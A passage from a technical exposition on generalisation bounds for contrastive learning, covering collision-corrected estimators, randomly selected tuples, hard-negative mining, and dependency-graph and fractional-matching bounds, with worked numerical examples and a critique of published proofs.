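Treating the classes jointly requires each block to contain tuples from many classes. This is awkward when collisions are excluded, because the anchor's class determines which points can serve as negatives. Hieu and Ledent therefore allow collisions at first and correct for them afterwards.

For each ordering of the points, the construction pairs points of the same class among the first $2\lfloor N/(k+2)\rfloor$ and divides the rest into groups of $k$, regardless of class. At most one point per class is left unpaired. With 10,000 points and $k=8$, this gives at least 995 independent tuples for ten classes and at least 500 for 1,000 classes.

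The proof keeps the two parts of the sample separate because negatives drawn from all the points left after choosing an anchor and a positive would include the anchor's class slightly too rarely. If that class had ten points out of 10,000, only eight would remain, so each negative would collide about 20 per cent less often than it should. This dependence is within a single tuple, so averaging over blocks does not remove it. The proof then shows that the simpler average, which draws negatives from all the remaining points, differs from the separated version by at most a term of order $BCk/N$.

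The correction uses the probability that at least one of $k$ negatives collides when we draw them from all classes:

$$\tau=1-\sum_{c=1}^C\rho_c(1-\rho_c)^k.$$

For $k=8$, this is $1-0.9^8=0.57$ with ten equal classes and $1-0.999^8=0.008$ with 1,000. Collisions become rare when there are many small classes.

Let $L^{\mathrm{any}}(f)$ be the expected loss when the negatives come from all classes, and let $L^{\mathrm{col}}(f)$ be the expected loss when one negative comes from the anchor's class and the other $k-1$ come from all classes. The corrected risk is

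$$\tilde L(f)=\frac{L^{\mathrm{any}}(f)-\tau L^{\mathrm{col}}(f)}{1-\tau}.$$

The debiased estimator replaces each quantity on the right with an estimate from the sample. For $C\ge k$, it satisfies with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\bigl|\tilde L_N(f)-\tilde L(f)\bigr|\le O\left(\frac K{1-\tau}\sqrt{\frac kN}+\frac{B\sqrt C}{(1-\tau)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(C/\delta)}N}+\frac{BC\bigl(k+\log(C/\delta)\bigr)}{N(1-\tau)}\right).$$

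The first term contains the complexity of the model and usually dominates when the model is large and $N$ is large enough. It requires a number of points proportional to $k/(1-\tau)^2$. The table compares this requirement with those of the two class-by-class bounds for $k=8$. The table omits constants, logarithms and the complexity of the model, so only large differences between columns are meaningful.

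| Class distribution | Class by class, 2025 | Class by class, 2026: $\max(k,C)$ | Debiased: $k/(1-\tau)^2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 equal classes | 20 | 10 | 43 |
| One class at 0.1 per cent, nine equal | 2,000 | 10 | 52 |
| 1,000 equal classes | 2,000 | 1,000 | 8 |

The correction for collisions is large with ten classes and very small with 1,000. Hieu and Ledent summarise the condition for a rate of $k$ as having "enough small classes". More precisely, if classes with probability at most $1/k$ have a total probability of $\gamma$, then $1-\tau$ is at least $\gamma/4$ for $k\ge2$. One very common class does not greatly reduce $1-\tau$. If it has probability one half and every other class has probability at most $1/(k+1)$, then $1-\tau$ is at least 0.18.

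### The terms that still contain the number of classes

The remaining terms can be large. With 10,000 points, 1,000 equal classes and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is about $B$ even before multiplying by its constant, and the third is larger. The bound is then vacuous, because no gap can exceed $B$. With a million points instead, the second term falls to about $0.1B$.

The advantage is that $C$ no longer multiplies the model's complexity. For a network with $W$ parameters, the required number of points is of order $Wk/(1-\tau)^2+C/(1-\tau)^4$, ignoring logarithms, so the second term matters only if $W$ is below about $C/k$. With 1,000 classes and eight negatives, that threshold is about 125 parameters.

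Anchor-positive pairs start to appear when $N$ is around $\sqrt C$. For example, a sample of 100 points from 1,000 equal classes has 4,950 pairs, of which about five on average belong to the same class. Hieu and Ledent regard some dependence on $C$ as largely unavoidable. They argue that fewer than about $C$ points would give no anchor-positive pairs, but far fewer are enough, so the argument does not show that a uniform bound must contain a term of order $\sqrt{C/N}$.

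The theorem also sets a minimum sample size,

$$N\ge k\max\left(164k\log\frac{24C}\delta+\frac{100\log(12/\delta)}{k(1-\tau)},\;9C\right).$$

For $k=8$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 90,000 points with ten equal classes and 138,000 with 1,000 equal classes. The theorem does not apply to the pool of 10,000 points in the running calculation.

### The corrected risk and the original one

In *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, their slides for a talk on the same work, Nong and Ledent set the formula for $\tilde L$ equal to $L$ and state the bound for $L$. The paper calls $\tilde L$ a surrogate, and an erratum in its appendix confirms that the original proof covers $\tilde L$, not $L$.

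The two risks differ for two reasons. First, forcing one collision and leaving the other negatives free makes tuples with several collisions more likely than conditioning on at least one collision does. Second, tuples from common classes collide more often, so collision-free draws contain too few of them. If one class has probability one half, the others are tiny and $k=8$, the common class accounts for only 0.4 per cent of the collision-free draws but has half the weight in $L$. With equally likely classes and a single negative, neither problem arises and the formula is exact.

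The difference can be serious, even for the perfect model from the discussion of collisions. With ten equal classes and $k=8$, that model has $L^{\mathrm{any}}=0.48$ and $L^{\mathrm{col}}=0.95$, which give $\tilde L=-0.14$, although its true risk is practically zero and a logistic loss can never be negative. With 1,000 equal classes, the same calculation gives $-0.00001$, so the surrogate is harmless.

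The appendix now contains a bound for $L$ itself. It starts from tuples that may collide, sets the loss of those that do to zero, and divides the loss of each remaining tuple by $(1-N_c/N)^k$, an estimate of the probability that a tuple from class $c$ has no collision. This corrects each class separately, so the expectation approaches $L$. If every class has probability at most $1/(k+1)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the largest gap is at most

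$$O\left(K\sqrt{\frac kN}+B\sqrt{\frac{(C+k)\log(C/\delta)}N}+\frac{BC\bigl(k+\log(C/\delta)\bigr)}N\right).$$

The minimum sample size is also smaller, at $k\max(64\log(6C/\delta),\,9C)$. Again with $k=8$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 3,600 points for ten equal classes and 72,000 for 1,000 classes. For small classes, the bound for the original risk is therefore at least as useful as the bound for the surrogate.

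The general version is much weaker when one class is very common, because it requires a number of points proportional to $k/(1-\rho_{\max})^{2k}$. If half of all points belong to one class and $k=8$, the factor multiplying $k$ is $2^{16}=65{,}536$. The class-by-class bound, which depends on $\max(k,C)$, is far better in that case.

This exact estimator is almost the same as the old class-by-class one. The collision-free tuples from class $c$ make up a share

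$$\binom{N-N_c}k\Big/\binom{N-2}k$$

of all tuples with an anchor and positive from that class, and this share is close to $(1-N_c/N)^k$. When we divide by the latter, the two factors nearly cancel and leave the class average $U_c$ with a weight close to $N_c/N$. For 10,000 points in ten equal classes and $k=8$, the weights of the two estimators differ by 0.13 per cent.

The new bound therefore also holds for the old estimator when all classes are small, apart from a negligible difference. In this case the dependence on $C$ comes from the proof, although Nong and Ledent attribute it to the design of the class-by-class estimator. Someone who already trains on collision-free tuples can use the better rate without changing the training objective. Both bounds apply to the same average, so one can take the smaller.

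### Experiments with the two estimators

Hieu and Ledent also compared the class-by-class and debiased estimators as training objectives. The full averages contain far too many tuples to compute, so they trained on random selections of 3,000 tuples.

The first comparison used artificial data with 20 Gaussian classes, one of which contained half of the 5,000 points. With five negatives, the debiased objective gave a lower contrastive test loss on each of the five rarest classes.

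They then took samples of 5,000 images from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). One class again made up about half of each sample, and the sizes of the others decreased exponentially. After training a simple deep network, they fitted a linear classifier to its representations and measured performance on the five rarest classes. The F1 score combines precision, the share of predictions for a class that are correct, with recall, the share of the class that the classifier finds.

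On MNIST, the debiased objective's average F1 score rose from 0.92 with three negatives to 0.93 with seven, while the class-by-class objective's fell from 0.78 to 0.25. On FashionMNIST, both scores fell, from 0.75 to 0.36 for the debiased objective and from 0.56 to 0.15 for the class-by-class objective. Both did poorly on CIFAR-10, where the debiased objective scored between 0.18 and 0.21 and the class-by-class objective between 0.13 and 0.17. The older class-by-class objective had higher precision on CIFAR-10, with 0.29 against 0.25 for three negatives and 0.30 against 0.26 for seven.

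A second set of tests used a convolutional network and added the full CIFAR-100 dataset, which has 100 equally common classes. It also included SupCon, the supervised contrastive loss that Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020. The table gives F1 scores averaged over classes, with one SupCon result per dataset.

| Dataset | Negatives | Debiased | Class by class | SupCon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
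| MNIST, imbalanced | 3 | 0.982 | 0.777 | 0.984 |
| | 5 | 0.988 | 0.421 | |
| | 7 | 0.985 | 0.314 | |
| FashionMNIST, imbalanced | 3 | 0.420 | 0.322 | 0.875 |
| | 5 | 0.886 | 0.321 | |
| | 7 | 0.874 | 0.311 | |
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 3 | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.681 |
| | 5 | 0.641 | 0.637 | |
| | 7 | 0.648 | 0.651 | |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 3 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.292 |
| | 5 | 0.331 | 0.293 | |
| | 7 | 0.300 | 0.264 | |

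Over both sets of tests, the debiased objective beat the class-by-class one in 59 of 63 comparisons of precision, recall and F1, and the four exceptions were all on CIFAR-10. SupCon had the best F1 score on CIFAR-10 and did far better than the debiased objective on FashionMNIST with three negatives. On CIFAR-100 the debiased objective had a higher F1 score than SupCon in every comparison, but SupCon had higher recall in the comparison with seven negatives (0.31 against 0.29).

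These results provide little evidence about the bounds. The theorem for the debiased estimator requires more than 12,000 points for ten classes, even with three negatives, and the imbalanced samples had 5,000. The training procedure also differs from the estimator in the theorem. The estimator would give some colliding tuples negative weights, which can make training unstable, so the procedure leaves out collisions for every class with at most about $3\hat\tau N/k$ points, where $\hat\tau$ is the estimate of $\tau$. It then gives the tuples from such a class a weight of roughly $(1-N_c/N)^k/(1-\hat\tau)$.

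That weight favours rare classes. With five negatives, a tuple from a class with 1 per cent of the points counts about three times as much as one from a class with 20 per cent. Hieu and Ledent acknowledge this and do not claim it as new. Since most of the tests used imbalanced data, and the first set measured performance only on the rarest classes, the reweighting could explain much of the improvement even if the two estimators converge equally fast.

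CIFAR-100 is a useful check because its classes are equally common, so reweighting cannot help. With three negatives, $\hat\tau$ is 0.03, and the debiased procedure leaves out collisions for any class with less than about 3 per cent of the points. Every class has 1 per cent, so the procedure draws only collision-free tuples and gives each a weight of almost exactly 1, as the class-by-class procedure does. The same holds with five and seven negatives. The two procedures should perform equally well, apart from chance, but their F1 scores differ by up to 0.06. Either the runs vary by that much or the implementations differ in a way that is missing from the published procedure.

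## Training on a random selection of tuples

The bounds so far assume that training computes the loss on every valid tuple, which is rarely feasible because there are so many. Practitioners therefore draw $M$ tuples at random and train on those. The drawn tuples overlap irregularly, but a proof can use the randomness of the draw, which does not depend on the values of the points.

### Points error and selection error

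Let $\hat L_M(f)$ be the average loss over the drawn tuples. Then

$$L(f)-\hat L_M(f)=\underbrace{L(f)-U_N(f)}_{\text{points error}}+\underbrace{U_N(f)-\hat L_M(f)}_{\text{selection error}}.$$

The points error is the gap that would remain even if a computer could process every tuple, and the block argument bounds it. The selection error comes from averaging over $M$ tuples instead of all of them.

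We bound the selection error with the points held fixed. The possible tuples then form a fixed list, and $M$ draws with replacement are independent picks from that list, each with expected loss $U_N(f)$. The ghost sample is $M$ more picks from the same list. Exchanging a pick with its ghost preserves the joint distribution even if the tuples overlap, because the points are not random. We can therefore give each drawn tuple its own random sign, as Clémençon and colleagues show in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*. This argument does not bound the points error, because that bound must treat the points as random.

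If each part may fail with probability $\delta/2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$L(f)\le\hat L_M(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_q(\mathcal F)+2R_M(\mathcal F)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2q}}+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

Here $R_M(\mathcal F)$ is the complexity of the drawn tuples, averaged over the signs and the draws with the points held fixed.

The draws are independent only when the points are fixed. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Hieu and Ledent write that the tuples are independent "with or without conditioning", but this is true only with conditioning on the points. If a pool happens to contain many more coins showing $+1$ than $-1$, every pair drawn from it is likely to have a high average. The covariance between the losses on two draws is $\mathrm{Var}(U_N(f))$, which is 0.01 for the average of two coins from a pool of 100. Their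 theorem is unaffected, because its proof uses only the conditional independence.

Adding up the covariances gives the variance formula of Clémençon and colleagues, in which $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss on one tuple:

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat L_M(f)\bigr)=\Bigl(1-\frac1M\Bigr)\mathrm{Var}\bigl(U_N(f)\bigr)+\frac{\sigma^2}M.$$

More draws remove the last term but leave the variance that comes from the points.

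### Counting the draws as the sample size

It is a mistake to set $n=M$ in the standard bound and expect the whole bound to vanish as $M$ grows. In the coin example, treating all 4,950 pairs as independent already gave a bound that fails in most samples. Drawing 500,000 random pairs would lower the supposed bound to 0.005 and raise the failure rate to 92 per cent.

Clémençon and colleagues themselves make a version of this mistake in a result on choosing between function classes of different complexity. They apply McDiarmid's inequality to the $N$ points and the $M$ draws together, which is sound, but for losses between $-b$ and $b$ they let each point change the average by at most $2b/M$, as if it belonged to a single drawn tuple. A point belongs to about $tM/N$ drawn tuples on average, so it can change the average by about $2bt/N$. When $M$ is of the same order as $N$, as they recommend,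 the correction changes only the constant. For much larger $M$, their deviation term shrinks towards zero when it should level off.

### The two-term bound for contrastive learning

Hieu and Ledent analyse the following procedure for drawing a contrastive tuple.

1. Choose a class $c$ with probability $N_c/N$.
2. Draw two different points from that class as anchor and positive.
3. Draw $k$ different points from the other classes as negatives.

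Repeating this $M$ times gives the training set. With the points fixed, the expected loss of a draw is the class-by-class estimator, provided that every class in the pool can supply a tuple. Let $\hat f_M$ minimise the average loss over the drawn tuples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\hat f_M)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}L(f)\le O\left(\sum_c\rho_c\frac{K_c}{\sqrt{\tilde N}}+\hat R_M(\mathcal F)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(C/\delta)}{\tilde N}}+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}M}\right),$$

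where $\hat R_M(\mathcal F)$ is the complexity of the observed selection and $\tilde N$ is the effective sample size from their bound for all tuples. For linear maps and neural networks, $\hat R_M(\mathcal F)$ is of order $1/\sqrt M$ up to logarithms, so the whole bound is of order $1/\sqrt{\tilde N}+1/\sqrt M$.

The table shows how the two terms trade off when the points can form 50 disjoint tuples. The fifth column gives the number $n$ for which $1/\sqrt n$ equals the sum. The last column gives the true expected gap for the two coin functions and pairs from 100 coins.

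| Tuples drawn | Points term, $1/\sqrt{50}$ | Selection term, $1/\sqrt M$ | Sum | Equivalent $n$ | Expected largest gap, coins |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.283 | 12.5 | 0.112 |
| 500 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.186 | 28.9 | 0.084 |
| 5,000 | 0.141 | 0.014 | 0.156 | 41.3 | 0.080 |
| All | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 | 50 | 0.080 |

Fifty random pairs do worse than 50 disjoint ones because they leave out 36 of the 100 coins on average. Going from 50 draws to 500 removes most of the selection error, and a further increase to 5,000 helps little. In this small example, 5,000 draws also take more computation than evaluating all 4,950 pairs.

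The constants in the theorem are large. The last points term is $44B\sqrt{\log(16C/\delta)/(2\tilde N)}$. With ten equal classes, eight negatives and $\delta=0.05$, it falls below $B$ only when the pool has more than about 156,000 points. Part of the excess comes from a loose inequality for a single class, which has a factor of 8 in its confidence term where the argument with block gaps gives 1.

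### How many tuples to draw

Statisticians call the average over a random selection an incomplete U-statistic. Gunnar Blom introduced the idea in 1976, and Clémençon and colleagues extended it to whole function classes. Let $\Lambda$ be the number of possible tuples, let the losses lie between $-b$ and $b$, and let the class have VC dimension $V$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the selection error is at most

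$$b\sqrt{\frac{2\bigl(V\log(1+\Lambda)+\log(2/\delta)\bigr)}M}$$

for every function in the class. For zero-one losses, the proof needs only Hoeffding's inequality and a count of the patterns that the functions can produce on the fixed list. The size of the list enters through its logarithm, which grows like $t\log N$.

Since $q$ is proportional to $N$, the selection error has the same order as the points error once $M$ is proportional to $N$. Their rule is therefore to draw on the order of $N$ tuples, and more if the computing budget allows. *Randomized incomplete U-statistics in high dimensions* (2017) similarly makes the number of terms to compute independent of the tuple size.

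For the same number of pairs, drawing from the whole pool gives a smaller bound than using every pair from a small subset of points. With 10,000 points, drawing 10,000 pairs from the full pool gives $1/\sqrt{5{,}000}+1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.024$. Picking 142 points and using all of their pairs also gives about 10,000 pairs, but the points term alone is then $1/\sqrt{71}=0.119$.

Clémençon and colleagues compared drawing pairs at random with using the pairs within a subsample of the data. In metric learning on 50,000 artificial points, about 1,225 random pairs were enough to bring the risk within 5 per cent of the optimum, while the subsample needed more than 3,160 pairs. In a clustering problem with 5,000 points, using 5,000 random pairs led to the same choice of eight clusters as averaging over all pairs in all 100 repetitions, and took 0.1 seconds instead of 66. A subsample with the same number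 of pairs led to that choice in only 57 per cent of cases.

The same pattern appeared with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model using a small batch of data at each step. On MNIST, batches of 10 to 253 random pairs gave a lower test risk than batches of the same size that contained all pairs formed from a few images. The advantage shrank as the batches grew.

For a fixed loss, *Approximating high-dimensional infinite-order U-statistics* (2019) shows more precisely that in large samples the error is close to the sum of two independent Gaussian errors, one from the points and one from the selection, with the selection error scaled by $\sqrt{N/M}$ relative to the points error. By the variance formula, the two contribute about equally to the variance when $M=\sigma^2/\mathrm{Var}(U_N(f))$, which is the number of independent tuples whose average has the same variance as the average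 over all tuples. For 100 points, this number ranged from 50 for the average of two coins to 4,950 for their product. Ten times as many draws reduce the variance from the selection to about a tenth of the variance from the points.

For the product, drawing a number of pairs of order $N$ is not enough, because the points error shrinks like $1/N$ but the selection error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$. The faster rates for ranking also require more draws. Under the low-noise condition with exponent $\alpha$, Clémençon and colleagues preserve the rate $N^{-1/(2-\alpha)}$ with a number of pairs of order $N^{2/(2-\alpha)}$. For 10,000 items and $\alpha=1/2$, this is about 215,000 pairs out of 50 million, ignoring constants. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the required number approaches the order of all pairs.

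### Disjoint, selected and all tuples on MNIST

In Hieu and Ledent's MNIST experiment that started from 100 disjoint tuples, performance approached that of training on all valid tuples as $M$ grew. The two-term bound predicts this levelling-off.

Another version of the experiment started from 10,000 disjoint tuples. Random selections from the same images again improved both the contrastive loss and the accuracy of a linear classifier. This version did not include training on all valid tuples, so the remaining selection error could not be measured.

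The variance formula helps explain why random selections beat disjoint tuples. The bound does not, since adding a selection term can only make it larger. For $(x-x')^2/2$ and 100 uniform values, about 70 random pairs match the precision of 50 disjoint ones, and more pairs surpass it. For the average of two coin flips, random pairs never match the precision of disjoint ones. The MNIST result suggests that contrastive losses behave more like the squared difference than the average, though the experiment measured test performance and not the generalisation gap.

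### When the selection depends on the data

Many random triplets are too easy for a model to learn from, so practitioners often look for hard ones. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020) describes semi-hard mining, which uses the distance between anchor and positive to determine which negatives qualify. The method avoids the hardest negatives because they are often mislabelled or noisy and can make training collapse. *Theoretical Guarantees of Deep Embedding Losses Under Label Noise* (2018) distinguishes a random version, which draws any negative that is hard enough, from a fixed version, which takes the hardest negative that keeps the loss below the margin. The fixed version concentrates more heavily on hard negatives.

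Mining changes what the training average estimates. Suppose mining selects pairs of coins on which $(x+x')/2$ has its largest loss. Both coins show $+1$ in every selected pair, so this function has a loss of 1 and its negative has a loss of $-1$. Training on these pairs returns the negative, which has an empirical risk of $-1$ and a population risk of 0. The gap is 1 no matter how many points or pairs there are.

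How much of the proof still holds depends on how the tuples are selected. If the probabilities come from a model fixed in advance, the draws are still independent given the points and symmetrisation works, but it compares $\hat L_M(f)$ with a mined average instead of $U_N(f)$. If the model keeps learning between draws, the swap fails too, because replacing an early tuple would change the model and therefore the tuples selected later. Taking the hardest negative in the pool also rules out the block argument for the mined average, because whether a tuple is included depends on points outside it.

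One can still bound the plain population risk of the final model by drawing $M'$ new tuples uniformly from the same pool after training and computing their average loss. The model is already fixed by then, so the bound on the selection error has no complexity term. For losses between 0 and 1, 5,000 new tuples and a failure probability of 0.025, the selection error is at most 0.019. The points error is added to this. Its bound covers every function in the class at once, so it holds for whatever model mining produces, as long as the class was fixed in advance.

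Another option is to correct the training average by dividing each selected loss by the probability of selecting its tuple. With the appropriate normalisation, this gives an estimate of $U_N(f)$ that is unbiased given the points. Clémençon and colleagues note this for general sampling schemes, but their deviation bounds cover only selections that do not depend on the data. The method also requires every tuple to have a positive probability of selection, and fixed mining gives some tuples probability zero.

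A simple remedy is to toss a coin before each draw, choosing the tuple uniformly on heads and by mining on tails. Every tuple then has at least half its uniform probability, so no weight exceeds 2. For losses between 0 and $B$, the confidence term for selection at most doubles. If the model changes between draws, the weighted errors still have mean zero given the past, so a martingale inequality gives a bound for any finite class. The drawback is that the weighted objective is again the plain average, so mining affects only its variance and no longer shifts the emphasis towards hard tuples.

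For pairs, *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* allows any data-dependent sampling scheme inside the optimiser. Its guarantees use algorithmic stability (the trained model changes little when one data point changes) and PAC-Bayes arguments instead of symmetrisation. They cover stochastic gradient descent and a variant for adversarial training on convex problems, which excludes most deep networks.

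## Irregular overlap: dependency graphs and weighted tuples

Some training sets are fixed lists of tuples with no regular pattern, such as the pairs of documents that an assessor compared. The block representation does not apply to such a list, but we can still divide the tuples into groups in which no two tuples share a point, symmetrise within each group and add the results. This works for any list, provided that the points are independent and the tuples were chosen without using the points' values.

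### The dependency graph and its covers

The dependency graph has one vertex for each training tuple and an edge between any two vertices whose tuples share a point. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The tuples in such a set are disjoint, so they are independent because the points are independent.

Testing tuples for independence two at a time is not a safe way to draw the graph. Janson (2002), in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, considers the products $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ of three fair coins. Any two of these products are independent, but the third always equals the product of the other two. A graph based on pairwise tests would have no edges, which would wrongly imply that all three are jointly independent.

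A fractional cover is a collection of independent sets $I_1,I_2,\dots$ with positive weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$ such that, for each tuple, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. The fractional chromatic number $\chi_f$ is the smallest possible total weight of such a cover.

For example, the pairs 12, 23, 34, 45 and 51 form a ring. At most two of them can be mutually disjoint, so dividing them into sets of disjoint pairs takes three sets. A fractional cover needs a total weight of only $5/2$, which is the minimum. There are five ways to choose two disjoint pairs, and each pair appears in two of them, so giving every choice a weight of $1/2$ covers each pair exactly once.

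The effective sample size will turn out to be $M/\chi_f$, which is 2 for the ring. For all pairs of 100 points, a round-robin tournament schedule gives a cover with 99 rounds of 50 disjoint pairs, in which every pair appears once. No cover can have a smaller total weight, because the 99 pairs that contain point 1 must all be in different sets. So $\chi_f=99$ and the effective sample size is $4{,}950/99=50$, the same as from blocks.

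The exact value of $\chi_f$ can be hard to compute for a long irregular list, but any cover gives a valid bound. If no tuple overlaps with more than $\Delta$ others, a greedy procedure that puts each tuple into the first set containing no tuple that overlaps with it needs at most $\Delta+1$ sets. For all pairs of 100 points, that limit is 197 sets, and using it in the bound would halve the effective sample size from 50 to 25.

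### The fractional Rademacher bound

Usunier, Amini and Gallinari, in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data*, turned these covers into a Rademacher bound. Because the weights on each tuple add up to 1, we can rewrite the training average as

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M f(T_i)=\frac1M\sum_j w_j\sum_{i\in I_j}f(T_i).$$

Subtract this from the population risk and take the supremum separately for each set. As with blocks, this can only increase the value. The tuples within a set are independent, so the ordinary symmetrisation argument applies to each set:

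$$\mathbb E\sup_f\bigl(L(f)-\hat L_M(f)\bigr)\le\frac1M\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb E\sup_f\sum_{i\in I_j}\bigl(L(f)-f(T_i)\bigr)\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}^*(\mathcal F),$$

$$\mathrm{Rad}^*(\mathcal F)=\sum_j\frac{w_j|I_j|}M\,\mathrm{Rad}_{|I_j|}(\mathcal F).$$

$\mathrm{Rad}^*(\mathcal F)$ is the fractional Rademacher complexity, which is a weighted average of ordinary complexities because the numbers $w_j|I_j|$ add up to $M$. The definition here follows Zhang and Amini in leaving out the factor of 2, which Usunier and colleagues include in theirs.

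If $\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)\le c/\sqrt n$ for every $n$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}^*(\mathcal F)\le\frac cM\sum_j w_j\sqrt{|I_j|}\le c\sqrt{\frac{\chi_f}M}$$

for a cover with total weight $\chi_f$. In other words, a known complexity bound for independent examples carries over with $M/\chi_f$ in place of $n$. For linear functions whose weight vectors have length at most $r$, on examples whose feature vectors have length at most $\Gamma$, Zhang and Amini obtain $r\Gamma\sqrt{\chi_f/M}$.

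The confidence term comes from the same splitting. Janson's inequality states that for a single function with values in an interval of length $B$,

$$\Pr\bigl(L(f)-\hat L_M(f)\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2M\varepsilon^2}{\chi_fB^2}\right).$$

As with blocks, the proof applies Jensen's inequality to the exponential. The largest gap is not a sum of losses, so Usunier and colleagues extended the inequality to weighted sums of functions that each depend on a single independent set. The bound on the largest gap has this form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ therefore satisfies

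$$L(f)\le\hat L_M(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}^*(\mathcal F)+B\sqrt{\frac{\chi_f\log(1/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

For the two coin functions and all pairs of 100 coins, the tournament cover gives 0.505, the same as blocks. For one toss copied 100 times, all the pairs share coin 0, so every independent set contains only one pair and the effective sample size is 1. The complexity term is then 2, a correct but useless bound on a gap of 1.

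Bipartite ranking compares every positive item with every negative one. Once the labels are fixed, $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives form $n_+n_-$ pairs with $\chi_f=\max(n_+,n_-)$, so the effective sample size is $n_+n_-/\chi_f=\min(n_+,n_-)$. For example, 50 relevant documents and 1,000 irrelevant ones form 50,000 pairs, but the effective sample size is only 50.

### Whether the sets have to be independent

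Usunier and colleagues remark that symmetrisation requires the tuples in each sum to be independent, and Zhang and Amini repeat the remark almost word for word in their survey.

The 2013 paper on binary relations claimed instead that the symmetry argument still holds when pairs are dependent. The two positions conflict because that paper's proof puts pairs that share a point into the same sum. The example with three coins showed that the remark is right.

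Independent signs can be valid even when the losses are dependent. Suppose the points are uniform between $-1$ and 1, the training pairs join point 0 to each of 100 others, and the class contains only $xx'$ and $-xx'$. The losses are dependent because their magnitudes all depend on $|x_0|$. But flipping the signs of one partner and its ghost flips the sign of exactly one difference $f(T'_j)-f(T_j)$ and preserves the joint distribution, so independent signs are valid here. This argument relies on a special symmetry of the points and the functions that a general theorem can't assume.

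Covers also repair the 2013 result. Let the points be the vertices of a graph and the training pairs its edges, and let $\rho$ be the largest number of pairs that contain the same point. By Vizing's theorem, $\rho+1$ sets of disjoint pairs are enough to cover all the training pairs. Attaching the signs set by set gives a complexity term of order $\sqrt{(\rho+1)/M}$, which is essentially the earlier rate that the 2013 paper was meant to improve.

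### Two covers with the same total weight

Different optimal covers can give very different complexities, although Zhang and Amini, who note the dependence on the cover, expect the effect to be small in practice. Suppose a list has 10,000 disjoint pairs and another 100 pairs that all share one extra point and are otherwise disjoint. The 100 overlapping pairs must go into different sets, so $\chi_f=100$ and $M/\chi_f=101$.

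One optimal cover spreads the disjoint pairs evenly, so that each of 100 sets contains 101 pairs. Another puts all 10,000 disjoint pairs and one overlapping pair into a single large set and leaves 99 sets with one pair each. Both have a total weight of 100, but the complexity bound before the Cauchy–Schwarz step corresponds to an effective sample size of

$$\left(\frac M{\sum_j w_j\sqrt{|I_j|}}\right)^2.$$

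This is 101 for the even cover and about 2,576 for the uneven one. The confidence term improves by the same amount, because Janson's proof contains the same sum until the last line, where he simplifies it. He notes that the unsimplified version can be substantially better. Making the first set as large as possible is therefore worthwhile when constructing a cover by hand.

### Different overlap, same graph

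A dependency graph records whether two tuples overlap but not which point they share. Wang and colleagues compare two lists of tuples where this matters. In one, all tuples contain the same point. In the other, every two tuples overlap, but no point belongs to three of them. Both graphs have an edge between every two vertices, so $\chi_f=M$ and both effective sample sizes are 1.

That is reasonable for the first list, as we saw with the copied toss, but too pessimistic for the second. The smallest example is the pairs 12, 13 and 23. Averaging $(x+x')/2$ over these pairs gives the mean of three coins, which has variance $1/3$. A single pair has variance $1/2$, so for this function the three pairs reduce the variance as much as 1.5 independent pairs would.

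The difference can be larger when the tuples are larger. The seven triplets 124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672 and 713 use seven points, and every two triplets share exactly one point. They form the smallest projective plane. Wang and colleagues use projective planes to show how much worse the graph method can be. The plane of order nine has 91 points and 91 tuples of ten points each, and every two tuples share exactly one point. For this plane, the graph method gives an effective sample size of 1, while the method described next gives 9.1.

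The graph method's loss in effective sample size is limited when tuples are small. If no point belongs to more than $\omega$ tuples, each tuple overlaps with at most $t(\omega-1)$ others, so $\chi_f$ is less than $t\omega$. The effective sample size $M/\chi_f$ is therefore smaller than $M/\omega$ by less than a factor of $t$. For pairs, the loss is smaller still, because $\chi_f$ is at most $\omega+1$ by Vizing's theorem.

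### Fractional matching weights

Instead of sorting tuples into sets, Wang and colleagues limit how much weight each point can carry. A fractional matching gives every tuple a weight $a_i\ge0$ so that the weights of the tuples containing any one point add up to at most 1. Let $A=\sum_i a_i$. Training then minimises the weighted average

$$\hat L_a(f)=\frac1A\sum_{i=1}^M a_i f(T_i).$$

The key inequality says that for random variables $\xi_i$, each a function of the points in tuple $i$,

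$$\mathbb E\exp\Bigl(\sum_i a_i\xi_i\Bigr)\le\prod_i\bigl(\mathbb E e^{\xi_i}\bigr)^{a_i}.$$

If the tuples are independent and all the weights are 1, both sides are equal. For the pairs 12, 13 and 23 with weights of $1/2$, we hold points 2 and 3 fixed and average over point 1. Only $\xi_{12}$ and $\xi_{13}$ depend on point 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates them. Repeating this for points 2 and 3 finishes the proof. In general, a product of powers is concave when the exponents sum to at most 1, so Jensen's inequality allows the same step for every point.

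The usual exponential argument now gives, for one fixed function with values in an interval of length $B$,

$$\Pr\bigl(L(f)-\hat L_a(f)\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2A\varepsilon^2}{B^2}\right).$$

The effective sample size is $A$, so we want the largest possible total weight. Finding it is a linear program with one variable per tuple and one constraint per point:

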